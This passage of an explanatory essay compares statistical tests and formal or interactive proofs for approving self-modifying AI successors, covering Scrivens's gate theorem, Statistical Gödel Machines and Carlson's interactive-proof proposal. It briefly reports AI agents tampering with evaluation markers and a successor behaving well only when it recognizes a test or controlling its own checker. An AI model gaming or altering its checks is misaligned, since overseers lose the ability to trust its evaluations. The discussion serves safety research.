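where β is less than 1 and C is a constant. In the example, one valid choice is β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. With δₙ = 0.01/n², the right side shrinks like 1/n^(4/3), which has a finite total. The same argument works whenever the false-acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1, although values of p close to 1 need a larger β. Bounded risk then rules out continued usefulness.

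The argument doesn't cover every finite budget. The schedule 1/(n ln² n) also has a finite total, but it falls so slowly that, as Scrivens acknowledges, the best possible test may meet both conditions. For such cases, Scrivens calculates what a test can achieve in a limited number of steps. With the scores above, a million steps and a total budget of 1, the best test accepts about 87 safe changes out of a million. A budget of 1 is also far from safe, because if every proposal were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

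### How a proof avoids the limit

If "unsafe" means violating the specification, a sound proof gate accepts no unsafe changes. Its false-acceptance rate is 0 at every step, so it never has to become stricter.

Scrivens illustrates this with small neural networks that steer a simulated robot around obstacles. One network's paths always stay at least 0.292 units from any obstacle. A calculation shows that moving the weights a distance of 1 can shift a path by at most 141.1 units. Any change to the weights smaller than 0.292/141.1, or about 0.0021, is safe, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change. The accepted weights form a ball around the original ones. When the network reaches the edge of the ball, people can verify it again and draw a new ball around it.

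The ball is also a yes-or-no test, so the theorem can't apply to every such test. No unsafe changes lie inside the ball, so the theorem's assumption of overlap fails there. People therefore need a region they know to be free of unsafe changes, and a proof is one way to get that knowledge.

Scrivens's experiments support the contrast between tests and proofs less strongly than they appear to. In the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), all eighteen trained classifiers failed the two conditions, while a ball gate accepted all 500 changes it was given without an error. But the classifiers judged changes with a typical size of about 0.155, and the ball gate, with a radius of 0.0073, would have rejected nearly all of them. It accepted all 500 changes in its own trial because they were about 30 times smaller, and a gate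 that accepted everything would have done equally well in that trial.

The safe region also shrinks as networks grow. For a network with 17,408 weights, the proven radius was only 0.00003. For language models, Scrivens estimated rather than proved how much a change in the weights could matter. In a trial with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, "safe" meant only that the model hadn't become much worse at predicting text. All 50 changes tested inside the estimated safe region passed, but a true failure rate of 5% could still produce that result.

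Scrivens calls the theoretical paper a preprint and discusses how to divide it for a journal, so it had apparently not been peer reviewed. Its central inequality is standard and has a short proof. But the paper assumes that the evidence available to a gate is no better for the thousandth change than for the first, and this assumption is doubtful.

### Gathering more evidence

In the example with scores, suppose people average 23 independent measurements of each change instead of using one. The averages vary much less, so the scores of safe and unsafe changes barely overlap. A gate that accepts only one in a million unsafe changes can then accept about 52% of safe changes, up from 0.0087%. This works only if the errors are independent, so repeating a test that measures the wrong thing doesn't help.

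Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this idea to limit the total risk of accepting changes that bring no improvement. The system first freezes the candidate and then compares it with the current version on fresh data. The k-th comparison may have an error rate of at most

δ/[k(k + 1)]

where δ is now the budget for the system's whole life. These fractions add up to exactly δ. With a budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. Rejected candidates use up part of the budget too, because otherwise the system could keep trying until a useless change passed by luck.

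Later attempts need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose a candidate is better by 5 percentage points and people want a 90% chance of accepting it. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 9,500 comparisons are enough on the first attempt, 20,100 on the hundredth and 39,800 on the millionth. If the evidence for each attempt is limited, the system will eventually stop accepting changes, much as in Scrivens's theorem. Wu and colleagues note that a 2021 study of updates to medical software had already found this loss of statistical power.

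In a test on a small numerical task, when the system accepted changes after a brief screening, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With statistical confirmation, none of the 2,000 runs did, but the system needed almost nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each change worked equally well and needed fewer comparisons, so this experiment doesn't show that the lifetime budget helped. In another test, which involved training an image classifier, the method accepted a first candidate that was 11.9 points better and rejected a second that was no better than its parent.

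The guarantee covers average performance on a stated kind of task. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) also requires a higher average reward over users' tasks. A successor can meet this requirement by doing slightly better on 99.9% of tasks and causing a disaster on the rest. People could measure disasters separately, but to show with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than one task in a million, they would need about 3 million tests with no disasters.

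Even that result would apply only to tasks like those in the tests. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends continual checks because both the tasks and the evaluator can change over time. A successor that recognizes a test and behaves well only during it is a harder problem, since more tests of the same kind would make people more confident in the wrong conclusion. The method also depends on an evaluator and budget record that candidates can't change. Otherwise, an agent could tamper with them, as some Darwin Gödel Machine agents did with their markers.

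### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier gets evidence for a claim by asking the prover unpredictable questions. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) takes an example from a textbook, in which a color-blind verifier has two wallets that look identical to her. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts them behind her back, randomly decides whether to swap them, and asks which is which. If the wallets are the same color, the prover can only guess and has a 50% chance of being right.

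After k rounds, the chance that a false claim survives is 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds, about 1 in a million after 20, and less than 1 in 10³⁰ after 100. A more intelligent prover doesn't have better odds, because the answer depends on a random choice that the prover can't see.

An honest prover passes every round, so adding rounds makes the test stricter without excluding true claims, whereas a stricter test based on the scores did exclude them. If the first link in a chain uses 20 rounds and link n uses 2 log₂ n more than the first, rounded up, link 1,000 uses only 40 rounds. The chance of accepting a false claim anywhere in the chain stays below 1.6 in a million, however long the chain is.

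Carlson proposes using such methods between AI generations. People would question the first artificial general intelligence, which would later question its more powerful successor, and so on. The verifier at each link could be much weaker than the prover. Before this can work, people need:

- a property to verify, such as agreement with human values
- a mathematical representation of that property
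- an interactive proof method that works on the representation
- a source of random numbers that suits the method

The second requirement is the hardest, because nobody can ask about "safe behavior" in the way the verifier asks about wallets. Carlson suggests assigning a prime number to each rule in a system's control program and representing a course of behavior by the product of its rules' primes. In one example, the path to the question "Is task ethical?" is 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558, where 31 stands for the question. Because 558 is divisible by 31, the path must include the question, but this doesn't show that the system answers it correctly. The product also doesn't record the order of the steps, so a system that acted first and asked afterward would get the same number.

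In another, more practical example from Carlson, the verifier checks whether a successor's ethics program does the same as a stored reference copy. For programs of a certain restricted form, one can turn each into a polynomial and compare the two at random values. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 values, so checking one value chosen at random from 1,000 reveals the difference at least 99% of the time. Carlson's procedure has the prover calculate both results, but the verifier should do this itself, because a dishonest prover could falsely report that they match.

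A match shows only that the successor's ethics program is equivalent to the old one, not that the old one was good or that the rest of the successor complies with the new one. Carlson acknowledges that nobody can yet state ethical rules precisely enough for these methods, and that the methods would not be sufficient to keep people safe.

A related method, the probabilistically checkable proof, lets a verifier check a long proof by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols. This could help if a formal proof about a successor were too long for the verifier to read in full. The prover would still have to find the proof and write it in a special form that spreads any error throughout the text.

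### Combining tests with proofs

Statistical tests are well suited to checking the premises of a proof, such as how fast the tank fills when its drain is closed. Tests can also add a requirement beyond the proof. For example, people can refuse to use a successor that is proven to stay within its memory limit until it also passes tests for harmful advice. If those tests miss a problem, the guarantee about memory still holds.

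A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's could also supply candidates for a prover to verify. Low scores and failed proofs wouldn't matter during the search, as long as people used only a version with an accepted proof.

An interactive proof can replace an ordinary proof with little loss if it establishes the same formal statement. The reasoning is no longer certain, but the chance of error is tiny, known, and probably far smaller than the chance of a fault in the checker or the hardware. People still need a specification and a prover that can answer the verifier's questions.

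Approving a successor on test results alone weakens the guarantee much more. If that successor also controls the checker, a fault the tests missed can make every later approval worthless, as a gap in the kernel can.

People can limit this damage by keeping the checker and the successor's permissions outside the successor's control, and by requiring a proof that no update can change them. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) similarly recommends combining formal limits on an agent's authority and budget with automated tests of its code. People would then use tests only to judge properties nobody could specify, such as whether a successor gives sensible advice. A successor that passed the tests by luck or deception could still give bad advice, but it couldn't install its own replacement without a proof.
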